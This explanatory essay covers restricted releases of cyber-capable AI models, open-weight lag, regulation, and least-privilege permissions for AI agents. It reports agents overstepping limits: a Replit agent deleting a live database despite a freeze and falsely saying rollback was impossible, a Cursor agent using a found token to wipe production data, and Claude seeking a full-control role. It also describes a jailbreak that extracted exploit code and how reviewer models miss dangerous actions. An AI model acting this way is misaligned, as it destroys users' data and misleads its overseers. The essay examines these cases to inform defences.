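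Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from May, reported that the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their software. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated cyberattacks from start to finish.

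Fixing the flaws has gone much more slowly. Anthropic also used its models to search open-source software, which anyone can read and volunteers often maintain. By 2 November, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 projects, and maintainers had fixed 629 of those flaws, about 12 percent (Anthropic, 2026). Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write the fixes.

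Outsiders have questioned the figures. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found 421 fixes in one of Anthropic's public records and 202 in another. Of the flaws that both Claude and a project's maintainers had rated, Claude called 91.5 percent serious and the maintainers 51.3 percent. Garrity works for a company that sells data on software flaws, but anyone can repeat the comparison.

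In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws, and objects that Anthropic withholds the details. AISI's result makes his claim about Mythos hard to accept, but his objection to the secrecy is fair. Although Anthropic has a good reason to keep unfixed flaws secret, outsiders cannot fully judge whether the restriction was worth it without those details.

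### One model, two products

Anthropic expanded the programme on 2 June to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, each of which first had to meet its security requirements. A week later it released two versions of the same underlying model. The public got Claude Fable 5, which has extra safeguards, and the Glasswing partners got Claude Mythos 5.

The main safeguards are classifiers, separate AI systems that check each exchange for signs of misuse. If a request to Fable appears to involve hacking, biology or chemistry, an older and weaker Claude model answers it instead. The same happens if someone seems to be collecting answers to train a rival model. Anthropic set the classifiers to catch many harmless requests too, so that an attacker's request that narrowly avoids detection is still fairly safe. The classifiers intervened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions.

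Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a trick that would unlock a whole class of blocked uses, and found none. But AISI made progress towards one in a brief test, and Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to rule out universal jailbreaks. Blocking uses therefore still leaves the public exposed to harms the classifiers miss, including those they were never meant to catch, such as a well-written fraudulent email.

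Anthropic kept the split in November with Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, flagged requests still go to weaker models, and professionals can apply for looser safeguards if the standard ones hinder their legitimate work. Mythos 5.2 is for vetted security teams and life scientists, who apply through two verification programmes. By default, Anthropic keeps users' data from both models for 30 days to look for misuse. Both models cost the same, so access to Mythos depends on vetting rather than price.

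Vetting users may matter less than it seems. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports a test of hacking scenarios on which the new Mythos scored 76.3 percent, its predecessor, Mythos 5.1, scored 61.7 percent, and Opus 5.5, which is on general sale, scored 67.6 percent with its safeguards removed. Someone who got past all of Opus 5.5's safeguards would therefore have a model that did better on this test than Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had recently reserved for a small set of vetted organisations. As the models on general sale improve, the public relies increasingly on their safeguards rather than on vetting.

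A developer can also share a model's results without giving users direct access to it. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a product in which Mythos scans a customer's code and returns a list of flaws with suggested fixes. The customer cannot ask it to write an attack. This limit is promising because it restricts the model's output as well as who may use it. A dishonest customer could still submit somebody else's code to get a list of its flaws, so Anthropic has to check who owns the code.

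### OpenAI checks individuals

OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme lets individuals as well as companies apply for models with fewer restrictions on security work. It began in February 2026 with automated identity checks, and OpenAI later added higher tiers for people who prove they defend computer systems, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. On a help page, OpenAI now calls the programme Daybreak Access, with tiers named Blue and Red.

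Individual applicants must show government identification. Since 1 September they have also had to sign in with a passkey stored on a physical device, which makes a stolen password useless. Members who refuse drop back to ordinary access, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Companies must describe how they intend to use the models and accept extra contract terms. OpenAI also gave AISI and its American counterpart one of its specialised cyber models to test the safeguards.

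OpenAI's approach reaches far more defenders than Glasswing did at first, including consultants who work alone. But a person with real credentials can pass an identity check and still misuse the model. Anthropic's first partners had reputations and large businesses to lose, which probably made deliberate misuse less likely. The two programmes have since become more alike, because Anthropic now takes applications too.

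### How long does the head start last?

A restricted release protects people only until criminals can get an equally capable model elsewhere. The most likely source is an open-weight model. Estimates of how far open-weight models trail the best closed models range from about three to ten months.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how many days open-weight models took to match closed models' scores. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The gap seems to be wider in cybersecurity. *Open-weight models*, a running record kept by the research group Epoch AI, put it at six to seven months in October.

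The estimates differ partly because they measure different abilities. Raschka used general benchmark scores, and a model can catch up in general knowledge or programming before it catches up in hacking. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months on its broad index, much closer to Raschka's figure than to Epoch's figure for cybersecurity.

The measured gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public ones and eight to ten months on private ones. One likely reason is that developers can train on public questions, even by accident, which raises scores more than ability. Safeguards can also distort the comparison. Mozilla notes that one widely used index scored Fable 5 with its safeguards on, so a weaker model may have answered some of the questions, making the gap look smaller than it would against the unrestricted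 model.

Another difference is the date from which the lag is measured. Mythos Preview went to its first partners nine weeks before Fable 5 went on general sale. Measuring from the public release instead of the restricted one would shorten the lag by 63 days, which is two-thirds of Raschka's 93-day figure.

For hacking, the cybersecurity estimates are the better guide. A lag of six to seven months from April 2026 would put an open-weight equivalent of Mythos Preview in October or November, although an average for past models cannot give a date for one particular model. The gap may also be shrinking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measured a gap of four to seven months for two leading open models, compared with six to ten through most of 2025. Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it expected many other companies to have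 similar models within 6 to 12 months.

Restricting Mythos is useful even if it gives defenders only a few months, as long as they use the time well. Uren (2026) therefore overstated the case in June by concluding, in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, that the argument about restricting the model no longer mattered.

### What defenders can do in that time

Once maintainers know about a serious flaw that Mythos Preview has found, they take two weeks on average to fix it. By convention, whoever finds a flaw waits 90 days before publishing it, which is close to Raschka's 93-day lag. Three months is therefore enough time to fix one flaw in one program.

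Three to seven months would be enough time to fix only a small part of the reported flaws. The number of open-source fixes on Anthropic's dashboard rose from 421 around the start of September to 629 on 2 November, or roughly 100 a month. At that rate, maintainers would need more than three and a half years to fix the remaining 4,458 reported flaws. Many of these are minor, and some reports may be mistaken, so fixing just the dangerous ones could take much less time.

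A fix also does nothing until people install it. Microsoft had released a fix for the flaw behind WannaCry about two months before the attack, but many organisations had not installed it. AI makes such delays more dangerous. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, had turned Firefox fixes into working attacks for about $1,000 each. Mozilla had published those fixes in its code, but users had not yet received the updates.

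A temporary limit on a model's users can give defenders time to put lasting limits on what attackers can reach. The best use of that time may be work that does not depend on finding every flaw. A hospital can require a second proof of identity at login and practise restoring its records from backups, and a waterworks can install a one-way data link. These measures keep working after criminals get an equivalent model.

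### Who can refuse a release?

Anthropic and OpenAI mostly decide for themselves who can use their models. But on 12 June 2026, three days after Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came out, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny both models to all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented.

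The government imposed the controls because Amazon researchers had reported a way around Fable's safeguards. They got Fable to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that several weaker models could do the same. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99 percent of cases, and the government lifted the controls on 30 June.

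The order shows that a government can stop a release within a day if the model runs on one company's servers. It was otherwise a poor exposure limit. Nationality is a crude guide to who will misuse a model, and the suspension cut off defenders along with everyone else. Anthropic says the letter did not explain the security concern in any detail. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic accepted that government should be able to block unsafe releases, but said it should do so through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

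The main laws on advanced AI set few such limits. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 went further and would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December on condition that legislators bring it closer to California's law, and their amendments removed the ban.

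The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. Its safety chapter commits signatories to hold back a model if its risks are unacceptable, though each company writes its own criteria for which risks are unacceptable.

| Rule | What the developer writes and follows | Does it cover internal use? | Can an authority restrict a release? |
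|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, in force since January 2026 | A published safety framework, plus a report when it releases a new model | Yes, in the framework and in regular summaries to the state | No |
| RAISE Act, due to apply from January 2027 | A similar framework, with incident reports due within 72 hours | Yes, much as in California | No, after the amendments |
| EU Code of Practice, 2025 | A framework and a report to the EU's AI Office before release | Only partly, since the duties attach to models on the EU market | Not under the code, but the AI Act lets the Commission restrict or recall a model |

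California and New York deserve credit for covering internal use, which comes first in any sequence of releases. But both laws let developers set their own limits and punish them for breaking those limits, so a company could comply by writing a lax framework and following it.

Under the Seveso rules, a planning authority can refuse a building permit before construction starts. The European Commission's power over AI models, which it has had since August 2026, is closer to withdrawing a model after release. That can work if the model runs on the developer's servers, but not if its weights can be downloaded. Downloadable weights are therefore the only kind of release that a regulator has to refuse in advance.

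Permits for AI models would also have drawbacks. In England a planning authority normally has 13 weeks (91 days) to decide a major application, about as long as Raschka's entire lag. Anthropic released three generations of Fable between June and November 2026. An authority would have to decide within weeks and would need staff who could test the models themselves.

One country's refusal would also have a limited effect. Mozilla reports that Washington considered banning open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. Banning American open weights would have kept models like Ergo off the market, but the more capable Kimi would still have been available from China.

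### Who is left out, and who gets in anyway?

Restricted release favours organisations the developer already knows. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes the two companies as a new centre of power that helps decide which defenders get the best tools. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which sell security software, were among the first Glasswing partners, while a smaller competitor outside the programme had no access to Mythos.

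Anthropic replies that protection extends beyond the partners, because fixing a flaw in a common program protects everyone who installs the update. It estimates that for most of the newer partners, a major attack on just one could affect more than 100 million people. This is a strong reason to start with them, but it does not explain why a private company should be the one to choose them. An independent body could apply published criteria and hear appeals without giving access to any more people.

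Another objection is that the restriction slows defence. Anthropic estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations will probably need the most advanced tools, and about 200 had access in June. This may not matter much yet for open-source software, since the maintainers already have more reports than they can handle. It matters more for companies that fix their own code. In three weeks Anthropic's customers used a weaker public model to fix over 2,100 flaws, while the open-source maintainers had fixed only 75 of the serious ones reported to them since April. Wider access would probably help most where the same people can find and fix a flaw.

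But each new user is another way in for outsiders. If every approved organisation independently has the same yearly chance p of letting one in, then for n organisations:

chance of at least one leak per year = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is 1 percent, 50 organisations give a 39 percent chance of a leak and 200 give an 87 percent chance.

The first known leak of Mythos Preview happened on 7 April, the day Anthropic announced the model, when a group on the chat service Discord gained access to it. Fortune (2026) reports that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor and that the group guessed where the model was from details leaked earlier. The group was still using the model two weeks later, though not for attacks. Tech Brew (2026) pointed out in its headline that the group had Mythos before CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency.

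The leak shows that vetting a company does not vet its contractors. It could have been worse, but the group had access to the model without having a copy of it, so Anthropic could still cut off the group's access. OpenAI's physical passkeys would make this kind of entry harder but would not stop a contractor from misusing a valid one.

### How close does this come to a safety distance?

Limiting a model's users resembles a safety distance in one important respect, because the protection does not depend on how the model behaves. If Mythos would help with any attack, a criminal without access still could not ask it to. Blocking certain uses resembles a safety distance less closely. The classifiers are separate from the model, like a sealed building around a chlorine tank, but the developer maintains both, and anyone in the world may keep looking for ways past the classifiers.

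An inspector could in principle measure both kinds of limit, by counting the approved organisations and testing how often the classifiers stop a standard set of attacks. At present, outsiders mostly depend on what the developers choose to publish.

The limits do not reliably tighten as the hazard grows. OpenAI promises safeguards that rise with capability, but more organisations can apply to use Mythos 5.2 than earlier versions, even though it is better at hacking. Anthropic's reason is sensible, since withholding a skill does less good when rivals are about to offer it. This is still a form of encroachment, and the developer cannot stop it alone because the pressure comes from other companies' models.

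The largest gap is that nobody outside the company has to agree to the limit. Legislators could close much of it by requiring developers to tell a regulator before releasing any model that passes an agreed threshold for dangerous skills, even if only to a few partners. The regulator would have perhaps 30 days to narrow the set of users or demand stronger blocks, and would have to publish its reasons. If it missed the deadline, the developer could release the model on its own servers, because it could still withdraw it. A release of downloadable weights should have to wait for the regulator's decision.

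## Can limits on AI agents' permissions contain harm?

Restricting who may use a model does not limit what the model can access, so an approved company can still connect an AI agent to every database it owns. The agent's permissions are the data, tools and accounts it is technically able to use and the actions it is technically able to take. The usual rule for setting them is least privilege, which means giving a program only the access its task needs. An agent that summarises sales figures needs to read the sales database, but not to change the figures or read the payroll.

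Telling an agent not to delete files doesn't remove its ability to delete them, but limiting its permissions can. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analyses 290 public reports of coding agents misusing their access to files, or of flaws that could let them do so. In 38 reports, the agent ignored an instruction. In 28, the session had grown so long that the instruction was no longer in the text the model was working from.

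### The main limits

The simplest limit is to let an agent read data but not change or delete it. A read-only agent cannot destroy a database, though it can still leak one.

An agent that has to change things can work in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can reach only certain files and connections. Of the 207 reports in which Zhong and colleagues found actual harm or a demonstrated attack, 42 percent involved harm outside the project the agent was working on. A well-configured sandbox would prevent much of that harm, but it does not protect the files inside it. It can also block legitimate work, such as testing a program, and many coding tools then offer to rerun the blocked command outside the sandbox.

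Credentials are the passwords, keys and tokens that let a person or program into a system. Limiting when a credential works is an example of Haddon's separation in time. A credential that works for only one hour a week is useless to a thief who finds it for more than 99 percent of the week.

Caps limit how much an agent can spend or how fast it can act. A company that caps each purchase also needs to cap the total, because an agent limited to $100 per purchase can still spend $100,000 by making 1,000 purchases.

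A company can require a person's approval for irreversible actions, such as wiping a disk. It can also keep backups in a separate account that the agent has no credentials for. If the agent deletes data, the company then loses only the changes made since the last backup and the time it takes to restore the rest.

### Two hundred databases

Suppose a company has 200 databases worth $10,000 each and gives an agent permission to delete any of them. The most the agent can destroy is:

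200 databases × $10,000 = $2,000,000

If the agent's credentials work on only five databases worth $10,000 each, it can destroy at most $50,000 worth of data. This limit holds whether the agent misreads a request or follows a criminal's instructions hidden in a web page, a trick called prompt injection, so the company does not have to predict which will happen.

Suppose the agent has a one in 1,000 chance each year of deleting everything it can reach. The average yearly loss is $2,000 with access to all 200 databases and $50 with access to five. To get the same reduction by improving the model, its developer would have to make the failure 40 times rarer, and the company could still lose $2 million in one day.

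These sums depend on the company having an accurate list of what the agent can reach. One common mistake is to share credentials between agents. The company might run 40 agents, each responsible for five databases, but give them all one credential that opens all 200. Any one of them could then destroy $2 million worth of data. If each agent has the same one in 1,000 chance of failing, the average loss is about $80,000 a year, compared with $2,000 if each agent has its own credential. Separate credentials don't prevent correlated failure, since 40 agents running on the same faulty model could each delete their five databases on the same day.

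The limit can also be misleading when systems are connected. The $10,000 figure might include the cost of rebuilding a database but not the losses of everyone who depends on it. If one of the five databases holds the bookings of 50 hotels, the $50,000 does not include the hotels' lost business.

An agent without permission to delete a database may be able to ask another agent that has permission to do it. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five other agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, describes a hypothetical company that lets a purchasing agent use its financial systems, email and contracts. Other agents come to trust the purchasing agent's output. An attacker who takes over one minor tool that the agent uses can then change contracts and approve payments, and the records look normal.

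Delegation can also hide where a task came from. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that when one agent delegates work to another, the second agent sees the first agent's instruction where the user's request would normally be. The task then looks fully authorised, even if the user never asked for it. Anthropic therefore checks the task when it is delegated, while it can still be compared with the user's original request.

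Finally, nobody can recall leaked information. Leaks of secrets made up 17 percent of the harmful cases in Zhong and colleagues' study. A company can replace a leaked password if it finds out in time, but it cannot replace a patient's medical history. For confidential data, the limit has to apply to the number of records an agent can read, and the best protection is to prevent an agent that reads them from sending anything out.

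### What went wrong in practice

In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an app with an AI coding agent from Replit. Nolan (2025) reported in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database* that the agent deleted the app's live database even though Lemkin had ordered a freeze on code changes. The database held records of 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies, according to Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company's Live Database*.

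The agent wrongly told Lemkin that it could not undo the deletion. The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database* notes that Replit's documentation described a rollback that covered database changes, and *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* reports that Replit recovered the data.

The freeze failed because it was only an instruction, and the agent kept its write access. If the freeze had made the agent's access read-only, or if the agent had been working on a test copy, the live data would have been safe. Replit later separated development databases from live ones.

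A worse case followed on 24 April 2026 at PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car rental businesses. Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* gives the founder's account. An agent made by Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a test environment when a credential did not match. The agent found another token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider. The deletion took nine seconds and removed both the live database and its backups, which were on the same volume. The newest backup PocketOS could use was three months old, so on Saturday morning rental firms had no booking records for the customers at their counters.

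Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and did not know it could delete data. The project also had explicit safety rules, which did not stop the agent.

In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab reports that the company later recovered all the data from copies it kept elsewhere. Abdelwahab disputes Crane's claim that Railway offered no narrower tokens, but concedes that customers could not easily tell which one to choose. Both companies had reputations to protect, but they agree on the main facts, namely that the token gave access to the whole account and that Railway's system carried out the deletion at once.

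Several limits would have helped. A sandbox could have kept the agent away from the unrelated file, and a token valid only for the test environment could not have reached the live data. A token that could only change web addresses would have fit best, since changing them may well require access to the live service. Railway has since introduced a 48-hour delay before such deletions become final, which would have let Crane undo this deletion. A rate cap would have made no difference, because the agent needed only one command.

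In another case, TechRadar's *Do not let programs run commands on your machine* reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, allegedly deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds, or about 466 a second. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* attributes the loss to links that make one folder appear inside another. A rate cap that paused the agent after 100 deletions might have saved nearly all of the files, whatever the cause.

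Lemkin and Crane got their data back, but many others did not. Of the cases whose outcome Zhong and colleagues knew, 40 percent involved some permanent loss. Public reports cannot be used to estimate how often agents cause harm, because few people write about sessions in which nothing went wrong.

### Do people read what they approve?

Many coding agents ask for permission before they run a command, but this protects users only if they read the request. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 percent of these requests. Most commands are harmless, so the high approval rate does not prove carelessness. But users rejected 39 percent of the longer plans that Claude Code submitted for approval, which suggests that they paid more attention to those.

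An Anthropic experiment gives better evidence. A research company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding task, and partway through each session one request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than most developers. Anthropic was also using the results to promote an automatic alternative. Even so, developers three times as careful would still have approved most of the dangerous commands. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, likewise warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep work moving rather than growing trust.

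At the rate in the experiment, approval requests would reduce the average loss from dangerous commands by about a seventh. Limiting the agent to five databases instead of 200 would reduce that loss by 97.5 percent.

Anthropic's alternative is a separate AI model that reviews each action, and it blocked 89 percent of the same dangerous commands. In an earlier test on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, the reviewer missed 17 percent. In most of the misses, it recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. Anthropic still advises people to check high-stakes changes themselves. An automatic reviewer is a useful safeguard, but it can make mistakes, so it does not put a firm limit on the loss the way a narrow credential does.

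### How permissions grow

People who tire of approving requests often turn the requests off. By June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing rule that let some commands run without approval, and Anthropic says the share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Some rules allowed any command. Many more allowed any program written in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because a Python program can also delete files. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks turned off.

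Widening an agent's permissions is a form of encroachment, and it happens much faster than houses spread around a chemical plant. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) observes that "always allow" choices silently widen what an agent can do. Each choice saves a few seconds, and the user may never look at the full list of permissions again. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, and more experienced users grant it more freedom.

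Companies make similar mistakes when they review an agent's access only once, at the start. An agent can also seek more access than its task requires. At Anthropic, an employee asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing records, and Claude tried to use a role with full control of the cloud account, but the automatic reviewer stopped it.

### What governments recommend

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access, and to use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Each agent should have its own identity and credentials that expire when the job ends. Agents should not be able to change their own privileges or write to the logs of their own actions. The people who design or run the system, not the agent, should decide which actions need human approval.

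This advice is sound, and most of it would have helped PocketOS, but it is voluntary. The same document acknowledges that agents already operate in critical infrastructure and defence, where many tasks are sensitive and carry more than low risk.

Technical standards are at an earlier stage. In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, by Booth, Fisher and colleagues. According to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*, NIST wants to adapt the login and authorisation standards companies already use so that an investigator can trace an agent's action to the person who delegated it. The paper drew over 600 formal responses, and NIST was still presenting the feedback and its next steps in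 November (Galluzzo, 2026, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*).

Giving every agent its own identity would let a company shut out one faulty agent without stopping the rest. It would not limit what that agent could reach before being shut out, so each agent also needs narrow permissions.

### Should anyone build fully autonomous agents?

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) sorts AI systems into five levels by how much the model controls. The illustrative examples in the table do not come from the paper.

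| Level | What the model controls | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about what the program does next | Summarises a complaint for an employee |
| Router | Which of several set paths the program follows | Sends the complaint to billing or repairs |
| Tool call | Which tool to use, and with what details | Looks up the customer's account |
| Multi-step agent | What to do next and when to stop | Investigates the complaint across several systems |
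| Fully autonomous agent | New code, which it writes and runs | Writes a program to correct the accounts and runs it |

Mitchell and colleagues accept that more autonomous systems can be more useful, but they argue that each increase in autonomy takes control away from people and adds to the risk. An error in one step carries over into the next, and a criminal who hijacks the agent can do more with it. People may also trust the system more than they should. An agent free to write and run any code could override human control altogether, so they recommend stopping at systems that leave people some control.

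The levels measure how freely a model acts, not how much it can access. A fully autonomous agent may endanger nobody if it works on copies in a sealed sandbox. A model that only makes tool calls can ruin a company if it has a tool that deletes databases and a credential that gives access to all of them.

However, the ability to run code makes permissions harder to enforce. In 77 of the reports that Zhong and colleagues studied, an agent could use general-purpose commands to get around limits on its built-in tools. For example, an agent that could not open a file with its reading tool could display it with an ordinary system command. Limits on individual tools therefore do little to restrict an agent that can run any code, and only limits enforced outside the agent, by the operating system or the cloud provider, are dependable.

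Mitchell and colleagues define full autonomy as writing and running code "beyond predefined constraints". A coding agent that works within firmly enforced permissions is not fully autonomous by that definition. Their argument is convincing against agents without such limits, but weaker against agents that write code in general, which developers now use every day.

### Keeping agents useful

Tight permissions limit the useful work an agent can do, since an agent with access to five databases cannot repair a sixth. They also require more approvals, and an employee who has to grant access every few minutes may grant too much to save time. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a review of research and commercial products, found that users often have to choose between constant requests and an automatic reviewer they have little or no control over.

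A sandbox can reduce this conflict, because the agent needs no approval for work that cannot affect anything outside it. Anthropic reported that its sandbox cut approval requests by 84 percent. Another approach is to let the agent work freely but delay the effects. Zhong and colleagues built a file system called YoloFS that holds an agent's changes until the user accepts them. They tested it on 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, and in eight the agent noticed the damage and undid it. In the other three, the user could still reject the changes. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before and interrupted the user less.

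These are small tests by the system's own designers, but the principle is good. Reviewing the finished work once takes less effort than answering 50 requests along the way, and the reviewer can see what the agent did instead of guessing what a command will do. Review does not help once an agent has sent something out, so access to secrets and outside connections still needs to be limited in advance.

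### Who sets the permissions, and do they pass the test?

The developer of a model often has little say over what an agent can access. In the PocketOS case, Anthropic made the model, Cursor made the agent, PocketOS left the token where the agent could find it, and Railway decided what the token could do. A safety framework written by Anthropic could not have changed the token's permissions. The organisation that deploys an agent usually sets its permissions, and a small company may not have a security specialist to do this.

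The table applies the five-part test for a substitute for distance.

| Limit | Works if the model's safeguards fail? | Can outsiders measure it? | Can it tighten as the hazard grows? | Who usually sets it? | Does it resist encroachment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow credentials | Yes, if the agent cannot find a broader one | Yes, from access settings | Yes, by covering fewer systems | Deployer, from the provider's options | Only if they expire |
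| Sandbox | Yes, for whatever is outside it | Yes, by trying to get out | Yes, by closing connections | Deployer or user | Poorly, if it blocks useful work |
| Spending and rate caps | Yes, if the agent cannot raise them | Yes | Yes, by lowering them | Deployer or provider | Until someone raises them |
| Human approval | Often not, if requests are frequent | Partly, with planted test requests | Yes, by adding a second approver | User or deployer | Poorly |
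| Delayed deletion and separate backups | Yes, but not against leaks | Yes, by restoring a copy | Yes, with longer delays | Provider or deployer | Fairly well |

Narrow credentials come closest to a safety distance, because they limit the loss however badly the model behaves. Usually, nobody outside the company checks them. Inspectors could do so for the most dangerous uses, such as agents at a power company. They would need to search for every credential the agent could find, including forgotten ones, because the list of credentials that PocketOS meant its agent to use would have looked safe.

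For everyone else, cloud providers are well placed to set limits. Railway's 48-hour delay now covers all its customers, including those who have never thought about permissions, and it works whichever model or agent sends the command. Providers could also make the narrowest token the default and have broad ones expire. Customers would have less reason to undo a delay than to turn off approval requests, because the delay rarely interferes with ordinary work.
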